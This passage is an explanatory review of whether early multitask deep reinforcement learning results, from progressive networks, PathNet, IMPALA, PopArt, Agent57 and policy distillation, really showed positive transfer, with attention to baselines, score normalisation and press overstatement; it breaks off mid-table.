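# Did early claims of positive transfer in multitask deep reinforcement learning hold up?

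## What positive transfer means and how it is measured

Multitask deep reinforcement learning trains one neural network on several tasks by trial and error. Between 2016 and 2020, several laboratories reported that such a network did better at its tasks than separate networks, an improvement researchers call positive transfer, or that it had learned how to learn new tasks. They presented these results as a step toward general agents. Whether the reports held up depends on what the experiments found, which baseline each group chose, and how it averaged its scores.

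### One network, many tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without being shown the right answer. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of an agent that learns a game only from whether it wins or loses. In Breakout, an old Atari game, the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each broken brick earns points. The agent receives the picture on the screen, called a frame, and chooses whether to move the bat. These studies usually count training data in frames. The agent's moves are random at first. Eventually the bat hits the ball by luck, the agent gains points, and the training procedure makes the preceding moves a little more likely.

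The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy gives a probability for every available action in each state of the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities from pixels through several layers of arithmetic. Training changes the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in those layers.

Ordinarily each new task gets a new network. In multitask reinforcement learning one network, with one set of weights, has to serve for all of them. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) gives the standard objective. Let J_i(θ) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent with weights θ can expect on task i. With k tasks, training aims to maximise the plain average:

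J(θ) = [J_1(θ) + J_2(θ) + … + J_k(θ)] / k

An agent can raise that average while getting worse at some of the tasks. Some set-ups add a label to the input that identifies the task, while others require the agent to infer it. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) used the label only during training, so the finished agent had to infer the game from the images and the early rewards.

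Sharing weights across games can help or hurt. Layers that learn to track the ball in Breakout may also be useful in Pong. But an update that improves play in one game also changes weights used to play another, which can worsen play there. Researchers call this interference.

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) has a different goal. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning a policy that can adapt to any new task from a given distribution with as little data as possible. According to *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an ideal method should need fewer than ten trajectories, or recorded runs at the task, where ordinary training needs over 100,000 samples. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a multitask agent always meets the same tasks, so it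 never has to adapt to a new one. For example, a multitask Atari agent practises 57 games and then plays those 57, whereas a meta-RL agent practises many games and then gets a few rounds to learn another.

### Three claims under one name

Transfer on a task is a difference between two scores:

transfer on task i = (score on i after training with the other tasks) − (score on i after training without them)

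Transfer is positive when the difference is above zero and negative when it is below. The subtracted score normally comes from a single-task expert, an agent trained only on task i. Without that comparison, even a high multitask score is not evidence of transfer. The shared agent of Hessel and colleagues reached a median of 110% of the human reference level across 57 Atari games, which no single network had done before. But *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports a median of about 200% for Rainbow, which trains a separate network for each game. The two algorithms differ in too many ways for the gap to measure transfer, but it does show that a shared network can exceed the human level and still score lower than separate networks.

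The phrase "positive transfer" can stand for three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The shared agent may end with a higher score on the tasks it trained on. Taylor and Stone call this measure asymptotic performance, the level at which learning settles, and note that it can be hard to tell when an agent has reached it. Experimenters often stop training after a fixed number of frames, so a "final" score may come from an expert that is still improving.

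Positive transfer may also mean that the shared agent needs less data to reach the same score. This is measured by time to threshold, the number of frames the agent takes to reach a chosen score. The result depends on the threshold, since an agent can be quick to reach 30% but slow to reach 60%. Two agents can also finish with the same score after using very different amounts of data, in which case one has saved data without gaining in final score.

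The most ambitious claim is that an agent learns tasks outside the training set faster because of what it learned before. One measure is the jumpstart, the agent's advantage on the new task before any practice at it. Time to threshold also applies, but evaluators must decide whether to include the earlier training. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey were evaluated without it. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses the term weak transfer for results that exclude the earlier training and strong transfer for results that include it.

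The choice between weak and strong accounting can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent trains for 1 billion frames on other games and then needs 50 million frames to learn a new one, where a fresh network needs 200 million. Under the weak accounting, which counts only frames on the new game, the agent saves 150 million frames. The strong accounting includes the earlier training, so the agent has used 1.05 billion frames to the fresh network's 200 million. If it saves as much on every new game, its total falls below that of fresh networks only at the seventh.

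*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) still recommends all three measures, and treats success on a new task without further training as a jumpstart with an adaptation budget of zero. It also cautions that a headline success rate does not identify the source of a gain, which may come from a larger network, better tuning or more data rather than from transfer.

### Atari-57 and DMLab-30

Two sets of tasks recur in this literature. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both as tests for multitask agents and reported positive transfer on one of them.

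Atari-57 is a set of 57 Atari 2600 games. The games differ in their images, rules and reward sizes, so they share no obvious skill for a network to reuse. Espeholt and colleagues describe the set as hard for multitask learning and say that transfer between games is often negative.

DMLab-30 consists of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a simulator that shows a three-dimensional world in the first person. The tasks cover navigation, memory, planning, laser tag and following written instructions. However, Soyer, Purves and Espeholt (2018) stress in *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* that all the tasks share the same observation format and set of actions. Only two of the 30 have separate versions for testing, so a DMLab-30 score almost entirely measures performance on tasks the agent trained on.

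Transfer ought to come more easily on DMLab-30. An agent that can walk down a corridor without hitting the wall has a skill it can use in many of the tasks, and nothing comparable links Breakout to a submarine game. A gain there is weak grounds for expecting one on Atari. (Some later comparisons use Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks.)

### How much data the expert gets

If a shared agent trains on DMLab-30 for 10 billion frames, split evenly across the 30 tasks, it gets about 333 million frames per task. Comparing it with single-task experts requires deciding how many frames each expert should get.

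One answer is to give the expert 333 million frames, so that both agents have trained on the task equally. The shared agent has then also trained on about 9.7 billion frames from the other 29 tasks, and any advantage over an equally well-tuned expert must come from that extra training. This comparison fits the definition of transfer most closely. It is also a fair comparison for anyone who needs all 30 tasks done, because 30 experts at 333 million frames each use the same 10 billion frames in total. Hessel and colleagues count this way when they note that their Atari agent processed as many frames as 57 separate experts at 200 million each, or 11.4 billion.

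The other answer is 10 billion, so that each network sees the same total. The expert then gets thirty times as much practice at its own task as the shared agent does, and the shared agent wins only if frames from other tasks help at least as much as frames from the task itself. This test is severe, but a shared agent might still pass it on a task where rewards are so rare that an expert never starts learning, however long it trains. This is the relevant comparison for someone who cares about one task and can train for 10 billion frames.

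Comparing agents at equal data per task and at equal total data can give opposite results. On a hypothetical task, the expert scores 40% after 333 million frames and 60% after 10 billion, while the shared agent scores 50%. Transfer is +10 points with equal data per task and −10 with equal total data. Both figures are correct, so if a report of "positive transfer" omits how much data the expert was trained on, readers can't tell which comparison was used.

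Published learning curves need careful reading for the same reason. Espeholt and colleagues and Hessel and colleagues both plot frames summed across all tasks, so 10 billion frames on a DMLab-30 chart means about a third of a billion per task. Both groups also tuned their agents with population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and repeatedly passes on the settings of the best, but the charts count the frames of only one copy. Hessel and colleagues ran eight copies on DMLab-30, which at 10 billion frames each makes about 80 billion in all.

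Experimenters have to match more than data. Sharing will look good if the expert has a badly chosen learning rate, or if its scores come from another paper with different rules. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, which included removing the signal that a life had been lost and making the game repeat some actions at random. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN, a much earlier algorithm, when both trained under the same conditions.

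Good baselines also take a lot of computing time. The same group estimated that training one agent on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, or more than a year of machine time for 61 games. They could run only one seed (one random starting point for a training run) across the full set, and five seeds on 14 of the games. With one seed per game, a small difference between a shared agent and an expert may be due to chance.

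### From raw scores to an average

Adding up raw scores from different tasks gives a meaningless total. An extra 14 points is a large gain in Breakout but a negligible one in Alien, where players score in the thousands. An early remedy was to divide each score by that of an agent that plays at random, but *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) shows that this can still leave scores on very different scales. In Freeway the random agent scores close to zero, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalised scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent had a normalised score above 1.

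The usual method now is the human-normalised score. If s is the agent's score, r the score of random play and h that of a human reference player, then

human-normalised score = (s − r) / (h − r)

Random play gets 0% and the human player gets 100%. For Breakout, *Atari-5* (2022) lists a random score of 1.72 and a human score of 30.5, so an agent that scores 16 gets (16 − 1.72) / (30.5 − 1.72), or about 50%.

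Toromanoff and colleagues describe the usual human reference, which sets the 100% mark, as a beginner's level. The median world record on that scale is about 4,400%. The distance between r and h also varies a great deal between games. In the basketball game Double Dunk, random play scores −18.55 and the human scores −16.4, a gap of 2.15 points, so an agent with a raw score of zero gets a normalized score of 863%.

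Numbers that large can dominate an average. An agent that scores 1,000% on one game and 0% on nine others has a mean of 100%. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports a less extreme version of this pattern, in which leading agents scored above 1,000% on some games and often failed to learn at all on the few they could not master. Many researchers therefore report the median on Atari, though *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) warns that tuning for the games near the middle can raise the median while the mean stays poor.

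On DMLab-30 the custom is the mean capped score. Each task's score counts for at most 100%, and the average runs over all N tasks:

mean capped score = (1/N) × Σ min[1, (s_i − r_i) / (h_i − r_i)]

Espeholt and colleagues chose it to reward agents that solve many tasks over agents that become superhuman at one. That aim is reasonable for a multitask benchmark, but the choice has a side effect on the measurement of transfer, as an invented example with three tasks shows.

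| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean | Mean capped | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task experts | 150% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 63.3% | 50% |
| Shared agent | 100% | 55% | 45% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55% |
| Difference, in points | −50 | +5 | +5 | −13.3 | +3.3 | +5 |

The experts' uncapped mean is 13.3 points higher than the shared agent's. The cap cuts the expert's score on task A from 150% to 100%, which puts the shared agent 3.3 points ahead. The shared agent scored a third lower than the expert on task A, but the capped mean omits this loss because it doesn't count anything above the human reference. By the definition given earlier, transfer is negative on one task and positive on two, which only the scores for the separate tasks show.

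## What the announcements of 2016 to 2020 said

Abstracts and blog posts have little room for scores on each task, so readers of the early results depended heavily on the laboratories' wording. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and OpenAI, its American rival, published at least seven such announcements between 2016 and 2020. Only one, DeepMind's post on IMPALA, claimed that training on many tasks at once beat training on each task alone. The rest concerned learning tasks in sequence, adapting to new tasks, or scoring well across many games. Some press coverage nonetheless treated such results as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. In a few cases the researchers had made the connection themselves.

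### Learning games in sequence

The earliest of the seven was *Progressive Neural Networks*, by Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind. They wrote in the abstract that learning sequences of tasks, with transfer and without forgetting, "remains a key obstacle to achieving human-level intelligence", and called their method a step forward in that direction. A progressive network learns one game and then freezes the weights. For the next game it adds a new block of weights, which can also use what the frozen blocks compute. They claimed that the agent learns a new task faster because of earlier ones, which is the most ambitious of the three claims of transfer. The claim is not about a single set of weights that handles every task, since each game has its own block.

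Rusu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract than in the rest of the paper. In the abstract, they write that their method "outperforms common baselines based on pretraining and finetuning". In the introduction, they describe its transfer as "comparable (if not slightly better)" next to fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on the new task. They also report negative transfer on two of 12 Atari games, which the abstract does not mention. Under "Limitations", they add two points also left out of the abstract, that the network grows with every task and that someone has to tell it which task it is facing.

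A year later, another DeepMind group mentioned AGI in the first sentence of its abstract. In *PathNet*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) imagined many users training one giant network, each reusing parts that others had trained, and called their algorithm "a first step in this direction". PathNet searches for a good path through a network while it learns one task, freezes that path, and then searches for a new path for a second task. The abstract again makes a claim about new tasks, that the second task takes less time to learn than it would from scratch or with fine-tuning.

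The PathNet abstract opens with a giant network shared by many users, which it presents as an aspiration, and the experiments were much more modest. Fernando and colleagues trained "a fairly small network" on two tasks, one after the other. They list multitask learning among the paper's keywords but acknowledge near the end that the paper has "not yet" addressed it. They also report that some transfers slowed learning, and that they searched 243 settings for PathNet on Atari but only 45 for the controls.

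Some enthusiasts did not keep that distinction. Griffin (2017), in *Google DeepMind publishes breakthrough Artificial General Intelligence architecture*, called the "first step" a breakthrough and remarked that the paper had mostly gone unnoticed. Szymkowiak (2017) announced the paper on Medium under the title *DeepMind just published a mind blowing paper*.

Established outlets used similar language that spring about a different DeepMind result, a network that learned several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. Wade called it "a major step forward for AI" in *DeepMind research brings strong AI one step closer*, published in the trade magazine The Engineer. The Guardian's headline was *Google's DeepMind makes AI program that can learn like a human*, which Kirkpatrick (2017) reposted on the robotics site Robohub. Both headlines were close to the vocabulary DeepMind's researchers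 were using in their abstracts.

### The IMPALA post and the wrong 57 games

The post that Soyer and colleagues published on 5 February 2018 is mostly about speed, and they do not mention general intelligence. They explain how IMPALA spreads work over many machines, and report that on DMLab-30 it was ten times more data-efficient than A3C, an older algorithm, and reached double the final score. They mention transfer only in the last sentence, where they write that the agent "showed positive transfer from training in multi-task settings" compared with single-task training. They do not specify whether this means higher final scores, less data or both. The post's chart of scores has curves for IMPALA and A3C but none for single-task experts, so a reader could not judge how large the transfer was.

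The announcement doesn't mention Atari-57 either. In the paper, Espeholt and colleagues also trained one agent on all 57 games, and its mean score was 176.9% of the human reference, against 957.6% for experts with the same type of network. They reported both figures in one table, but their abstract could be misread as claiming positive transfer on Atari-57 too. They name DMLab-30 and Atari-57 together there, then write in the next sentence that IMPALA "crucially exhibits positive transfer between tasks". They don't specify that the transfer was on DMLab-30 until the body of the paper.

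MIT Technology Review got this wrong in a short item on IMPALA. It described an AI that played 57 Atari games and "showed signs of transferring what was learned from one game to another". It cited the tenfold gain in data efficiency and the doubled score as evidence of success. Those figures compare IMPALA with A3C, another shared agent, on DMLab-30, so they aren't evidence of transfer on either set of tasks. On Atari, the comparison with experts counted against transfer. The headline also referred to "new tasks", although IMPALA had been trained on nearly all the tasks on which Espeholt and colleagues scored it. The item did end cautiously, calling the result "a promising hint that transfer learning is plausible".

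Other coverage was less accurate. TNW (2018) reported that, according to the paper, the AI performed better than "both previous AI systems and humans". The shared agent's main scores in the paper were 49.4% on DMLab-30 and a median of 59.7% on Atari-57, on scales where the human reference is 100%. By August the blog Fanatical Futurist (2018) was writing about DeepMind's "revolutionary Impala AGI". It defined AGI as a single algorithm that learns several tasks with "positive memory transfer", and equated this with meta-learning. The blog carries little authority, but it shows that within six months a claim about 30 tasks in one simulator could be reported as the arrival of general intelligence.

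### Unseen levels and unseen images

OpenAI made a more testable claim in April. Its *Retro Contest* (2018) invited teams to build agents for levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog that the agents had never seen. Teams could train their agents beforehand on whatever they liked. Each agent could then practice on each test level for one million timesteps, or about 18 hours of play. In OpenAI's own tests with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, training on other Sonic levels first "nearly doubled" the score.

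This is a claim about learning new tasks, with a clear baseline (the same algorithm without the earlier training). It uses the weak accounting, which counts only practice on the test level. OpenAI concluded that transfer "can have a large and reliable effect", but the announcement also reported that people who had practised for two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level scored significantly higher than any of the algorithms.

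When OpenAI published the results on 22 June, the effect of transfer looked less dependable. During the contest, 229 teams had submitted solutions, and the final test used 11 new levels. Earlier training raised the score of Rainbow, the other main baseline, by about 10%, from 3,498 to 3,843, compared with a gain of close to 100% for PPO. The winning team used transfer and scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, but the second-place team trained from scratch on each test level and scored 4,446. It had adjusted Rainbow's settings and added a layer to the network, which raised the score by 27% over the standard version, more than earlier training had. The same team also tried training jointly on several levels and found that this hurt performance.

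OpenAI said it was surprised that some of the best entries were "simply tuned versions of our baseline algorithms". Comparing against a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the value of transfer. Pfau, Nichol and colleagues were also cautious in *Gym Retro*, OpenAI's post on the software behind the contest. They invited researchers interested in transfer and meta-learning to join the company, and said the full collection of games would probably need techniques nobody had developed yet.

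DeepMind's post on meta-RL, of 14 May 2018, was mainly about neuroscience. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain chemical dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner in its own right. They tested the idea by simulating six neuroscience experiments. One was a 1940s study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which hid food. The monkey saw the same pair six times, with left and right shuffled, and then a new pair. Over many pairs, monkeys learned to guess on the first trial and use the outcome to choose the object with food from then on.

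The simulated agent learned to do the same with pictures on a screen, even with "entirely new images never seen before". Its weights were frozen during the test, so it must have adapted through its memory of recent trials. The agent did learn how to learn, but a "new task" in this experiment is a new pair of pictures under the same rule. Wang and colleagues say that the tasks within each experiment share "the same underlying principles".

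Elsewhere in the post, they write more broadly that the agent adapted across "a wide domain of tasks with different rules and structures" and learned "general principles about how to learn efficiently". They compare it with animals but give no score for an agent without meta-learning. In a DeepMind report the following year, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) more carefully described meta-learning as a way to adapt to any task "within a target class", which leaves open what happens outside the class.

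### One agent or 57

In September 2018, van Hasselt and Hessel (2018) of DeepMind reported in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* that one network had learned all 57 Atari games, with median performance above human level. They used PopArt, a method that evens out the differences in reward size between games. Earlier researchers had used one algorithm to learn many games, but it produced a separate expert for each, and the new goal was "a single general agent". They called the result the first "superhuman performance on this kind of multi-task environment" by a single agent.

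"Superhuman" refers only to the median. With a median of 110%, an agent could still score below human level on as many as 28 of the 57 games. An early abstract by Hessel and colleagues was easier to misread. It described a policy that "exceeds median human performance across all games", which sounds as if the policy beat humans on every game.

The post also makes none of the three claims of transfer. Its baseline, IMPALA without PopArt, is another shared network, so the comparison shows that PopArt improves shared training. The post gives no scores for separate networks, so it doesn't show whether shared training is better than separate training.

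DeepMind's leaders did not claim that general intelligence was close. That December, cofounder Demis Hassabis told the news site VentureBeat, "There's still much further to go." Slashdot quoted the remark in *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*.

The announcement of Agent57, on 31 March 2020, used the word "general" more freely. Under the heading "How to measure Artificial General Intelligence?", Badia and colleagues argued that an agent counts as intelligent if it does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks. They used two imaginary agents and 20 tasks to illustrate why an average can't show this. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and zero on the other eight, for a mean of 240%. Agent B scores 150% on all 20. A has the higher mean, but B is more general because it doesn't fail any of the tasks.

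Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games, and Badia and colleagues called it "a more general agent" than any before it on the benchmark. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had higher mean and median scores, but its human-normalized score at the fifth percentile of games was 0.03%, compared with 116.67% for Agent57.

However, no single Agent57 network played all 57 games. MIT Technology Review, which had misread the IMPALA result, correctly reported that Agent57 "cannot learn to play 57 games at once" and has to retrain for each one, a point that "often gets missed". The technical paper by Badia and colleagues is consistent with this. The algorithm and its settings stay the same from game to game, but the agent's exploration specialises to "the particular game it is learning". Agent57 took 78 billion frames to reach human level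 on Skiing, nearly seven times what the shared PopArt agent used for all 57 games together.

Agent57 was retrained for each game, so nothing it learned in one could help it in another, and its scores are not evidence about transfer, positive or negative. The blog post doesn't mention the retraining. In the terms van Hasselt and Hessel had used 18 months earlier, Agent57 was 57 expert agents trained by a general algorithm. Both uses of "general agent" are defensible, but a reader who followed DeepMind's blog would have had trouble noticing that the meaning had changed.

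Much of the press overlooked the retraining. TNW's *DeepMind's new AI can beat humans at 57 Atari games* (2020) called Agent57 "a highly versatile system" without mentioning it. The article also wrongly said that separate computers studied different aspects of the games and fed their findings to a single controller. Each of the agent's many workers plays its own copy of the game and has its own controller, which chooses how much to explore and how far ahead to value rewards. Synced's *Google DeepMind 'Agent 57' Beats Human Baselines Across Atari Games Suite* (2020) placed the result on DeepMind's path to AGI. GamesBeat was more balanced and quoted the researchers' caution that the result "by no means marks the end of Atari research". The researchers had also written that the agent needed a great deal of computation and that every current algorithm was far from optimal play in some games.

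A day after the announcement, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, compared the result with a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when an AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only about 20 people answered each version of the question. The question did not require one network for all games, so retraining Agent57 for each game did not disqualify it. Grace thought the task was more likely than not already feasible, which would be earlier than most respondents expected, but advised waiting for a few more such results "before reading much into it".

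The table lists what each announcement claimed and the baseline it named.

| Announcement | Claim about transfer | Baseline named | Reference to general agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks, abstract, 2016 | Learns new tasks faster after earlier ones | Yes: pretraining and fine-tuning | "Human-level intelligence" |
| PathNet, abstract, 2017 | Learns a second task faster | Yes: training from scratch and fine-tuning | AGI, in the first sentence |
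| IMPALA, post, 5 February 2018 | Shared training beats single-task training; final score or data not specified | Yes, but without expert scores | None |
| Retro Contest, launch post, 5 April 2018 | Higher score on unseen levels after equal practice there | Yes: PPO without earlier training, other algorithms, human players | None |
| Meta-RL, post, 14 May 2018 | Adapts quickly to new tasks of a familiar kind | No, only a comparison with animals | None |
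| PopArt, post, 13 September 2018 | None; one network has a median above human level | Shared IMPALA agent without PopArt; no experts | "A single general agent" |
| Agent57, post, 31 March 2020 | None; the agent retrains for each game | Human reference and earlier agents | "A more general agent"; a heading on measuring AGI |

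## Early experiments with distilled, growing and shared networks

The most direct way to build a multitask agent is to let one network play several games in turn and learn from the rewards of all of them. Two groups tried this on Atari in 2015 and got poor results. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) at the University of Toronto trained a single DQN on eight games in *Actor-Mimic*. It played a few of them reasonably well, including Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) at DeepMind trained a shared DQN on three games in *Policy Distillation*. It scored lower than separate DQNs on all three, averaging 83.5% of their performance. Preliminary versions trained on ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

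So plain shared training had produced negative transfer before any laboratory reported positive transfer. The DeepMind group blamed interference between the games, differences in reward size and the instability of DQN. Between November 2015 and July 2017, these two papers and three more from DeepMind proposed ways to avoid negative transfer. The new methods copied trained experts, gave each new task fresh weights, or tied separate networks together. All five papers reported some success, but most of the successful experiments did not involve a single network learning many tasks from reward.

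### Copying trained experts

Both 2015 papers use the same basic idea, and according to a survey, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they appeared online on the same day. The experimenters first train a separate DQN expert on each game. For every state s and action a, an expert outputs a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action. The range of these estimates can vary widely from game to game, and Parisotto and colleagues found it difficult to make one network copy them directly. The next step therefore turns them into probabilities:

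p_E(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a)/τ] / Σ_b exp[Q(s, b)/τ]

The sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action, and a low value puts nearly all the weight on it. Finally, a new network called the student learns to output the same probabilities. Actor-Mimic trains it to minimise the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_a p_E(a | s) log p_S(a | s)

which is lowest when the student's probabilities p_S equal the expert's. Policy distillation uses a closely related loss, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The data also come from different players. In Actor-Mimic the student plays and the expert supplies the right answer for each state the student reaches, while in policy distillation the teacher plays and the student learns from the recordings.

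Parisotto and colleagues chose their games from a pool of 20, 19 of which DQN already played at a superhuman level. The student was the same size as one expert and trained for 25 million frames per game, while the experts trained for up to 50 million. Averaged over two trained students, its mean score late in training was higher than the expert's on three games (288% of the expert's score on Atlantis, 127% on Breakout and 109% on Enduro) and lower on five (94% on Boxing, 78% on Pong, 68% on Space Invaders, 59% on Crazy Climber and 28% on Seaquest). Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which is a generous description of 59% on Crazy Climber.

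The student's lead on Atlantis mostly reflects the expert's very unstable play. The expert averaged 57,279 over its last ten test rounds, but its best round reached 541,000. If we compare the networks by their best rounds instead, the student's lead on Atlantis shrinks to 8%, and the student scores below the expert on all seven other games.

Policy distillation seems to offer better evidence of transfer. A student network that copied three teachers, for Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert, reached a geometric mean of 116.9% of their scores. It beat each game's teacher, by 50% on Q\*bert.

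However, a control in the same paper explains most of this gain. Rusu and colleagues also trained students of the teacher's size that each copied a single teacher. On the same three games, those students scored 103.5%, 100.9% and 155.0%, a geometric mean of 117.4%. Copying a single DQN into a new network already improved on the DQN, and adding two more games made no difference to the average.

The shared student did worse with ten games. The group fixed the list of games before starting the research, choosing games on which DQN's play ranged from superhuman to below human level. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's. The single-game students here have a quarter of the teacher's weights.

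| Game | Student of ten teachers | Student of one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 55.2 | 87.1 |
| Breakout | 71.1 | 105.6 |
| Enduro | 128.9 | 142.5 |
| Freeway | 102.9 | 103.5 |
| Ms. Pacman | 89.3 | 102.5 |
| Pong | 99.6 | 100.6 |
| Q\*bert | 132.9 | 129.6 |
| River Raid | 106.4 | 109.3 |
| Seaquest | 154.7 | 142.7 |
| Space Invaders | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| Geometric mean | 89.3 | 108.3 |

The shared student scored higher than the teachers on five games and lower on five. The single-game student is a fairer baseline for transfer because it also benefits from copying. It beat the shared student on eight of the ten games. The gap on Freeway and Pong is a point or less, which could easily be chance, since the table shows no spread across seeds. But the shared student should have had a large advantage, because its network had about 16 times as many weights as a single-game student's and it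 learned from about 3,400 hours of play per game instead of 500.

The paper's abstract states without qualification that the multitask student "outperforms the single-task teachers", but this is true only of the three-game experiment. The error spread to *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, which describes the students in both 2015 papers as matching or outperforming their teachers. However, Actor-Mimic's student scored about a quarter as much as its expert on Seaquest, and the ten-game student scored about a third as much as its teacher on Space Invaders.

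These experiments show that one network of moderate size can hold workable policies for eight or ten Atari games. The shared DQNs had done so badly that this was in doubt, and the result suggests that they had trouble learning the policies rather than storing them. The experiments can't show that learning many games together helps, because the experts had already explored the games and learned which actions earn reward. The method still requires training an expert for every game.

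*A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (2016), by another group, soon adapted policy distillation to Minecraft. It used a different loss and a different game, so it reused the technique without checking the Atari scores.

### Starting a new game from old ones

Parisotto and colleagues also asked whether a student could learn a new game faster. They trained a much larger student on 13 games, for 4 million frames each, then removed its output layer and continued training it as an ordinary DQN on one of seven new games. The baseline was the same network with random starting weights. They tested two kinds of student, one that copied only the experts' action probabilities and one that also learned to predict the experts' internal features.

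By their account, pretraining clearly sped up learning on three games (Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball), had a slight effect on two (Krull and Road Runner), did not help on Gopher and slowed learning on Robotank. After 5 million frames of Star Gunner, the feature-copying student averaged 36,070 points and the random network 1,508. But by 10 million frames the student had reached 56,839 and the random network 45,322, so most of the benefit was in speed. On Robotank, the random network finished with 34 points and both students with about 23.

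Copying features produced the large gain on Star Gunner, but on Breakout the student that copied features scored 226 points, below the random network's 259. The student that copied only actions scored 311. Each score is an average over four test periods, and the accompanying description does not include the number of training runs.

Parisotto and colleagues report savings of up to 5 million frames in each of the three successful games. This is a real gain under the weak accounting. The strong accounting also includes the 52 million frames used for pretraining, which would take 11 such games to offset, even without counting the experts' training.

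Progressive networks approach the same problem by freezing the block of weights, or column, that learned each earlier task. For task k the program adds a new column with random weights. Each layer of that column receives the output of its own previous layer and, through side connections, the output of the matching layer in every older column:

h_i(k) = f[ W_i(k) h_{i−1}(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i(k, j) h_{i−1}(j) ]

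Here h_i(k) is the output of layer i in column k, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the weights of the side connections, and f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts only W and U for the new column. The new column can learn to use old features that are useful, such as a detector for a moving ball, and ignore the rest.

Rusu and colleagues trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then tested transfer to 12 other randomly chosen Atari games. They measured the area under the learning curve, meaning the average score over all of training, and divided it by the area for a single network that learned the game from scratch. For each condition they ran 25 jobs with different seeds and settings, and averaged the best three. This average estimates what a well-tuned run can achieve, and a typical run would do worse.

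Progressive networks showed positive transfer on eight of the 12 games, negative transfer on two and no clear effect on the other two. Ordinary fine-tuning showed positive transfer on five, but the two methods had similar averages. A progressive network with two columns had a mean of 132% and a median of 112%, while fine-tuning had 133% and 110%. Networks with more columns reached a mean of 141% and a median of 116%, but they had also been trained on more games.

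As one control, Rusu and colleagues trained a two-column network whose first column was random and frozen, so it had learned nothing. On Atari this network scored 96%, which means the extra weights alone did not help there. But it averaged 134% on a set of modified versions of Pong and 185% in Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes. The progressive network's mean of 491% in Labyrinth therefore includes some gain that did not come from earlier tasks. The medians in Labyrinth were 115% with a trained first column and 108% with a random one.

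The group also studied why transfer sometimes hurt performance. They measured how strongly the new policy depended on each column, and found the worst results where it relied entirely on the old columns' image-processing layers and learned no new visual features. The best results came from a mixture of old and new features. They suggested that familiar features may lead training quickly to a mediocre policy, where it gets stuck.

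A progressive network avoids forgetting by adding weights, and in the basic design the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. New learning can't interfere with old tasks, so the design doesn't test whether a single set of weights could handle them all.

### Searching for a path

PathNet keeps the network at a fixed size and searches for the part of it to use. For Atari, Fernando and colleagues built four layers of ten small modules each. A path is a selection of these modules, typically at most four per layer. The search begins with 64 random paths, one for each of 64 parallel workers. Each worker plays about ten episodes with its path, while ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights along it. The worker then compares its total reward with those of 20 others. If any did better, it copies the best of their paths with a few random changes. Otherwise it keeps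 its own.

Over time the workers converge on one path. Before the second game, the program freezes that path and resets all the other weights. The frozen path stays active, so the new path can use its features, much like those of an old column in a progressive network.

Fernando and colleagues used the same three source games and 12 target games as the progressive networks study, which makes 36 pairs. The table gives the area under PathNet's learning curve relative to that of a fixed path trained from scratch, so any figure below 1 is negative transfer.

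| Target game | After Pong | After Seaquest | After River Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Asterix | 0.58 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Boxing | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Centipede | 1.43 | 2.22 | 2.15 |
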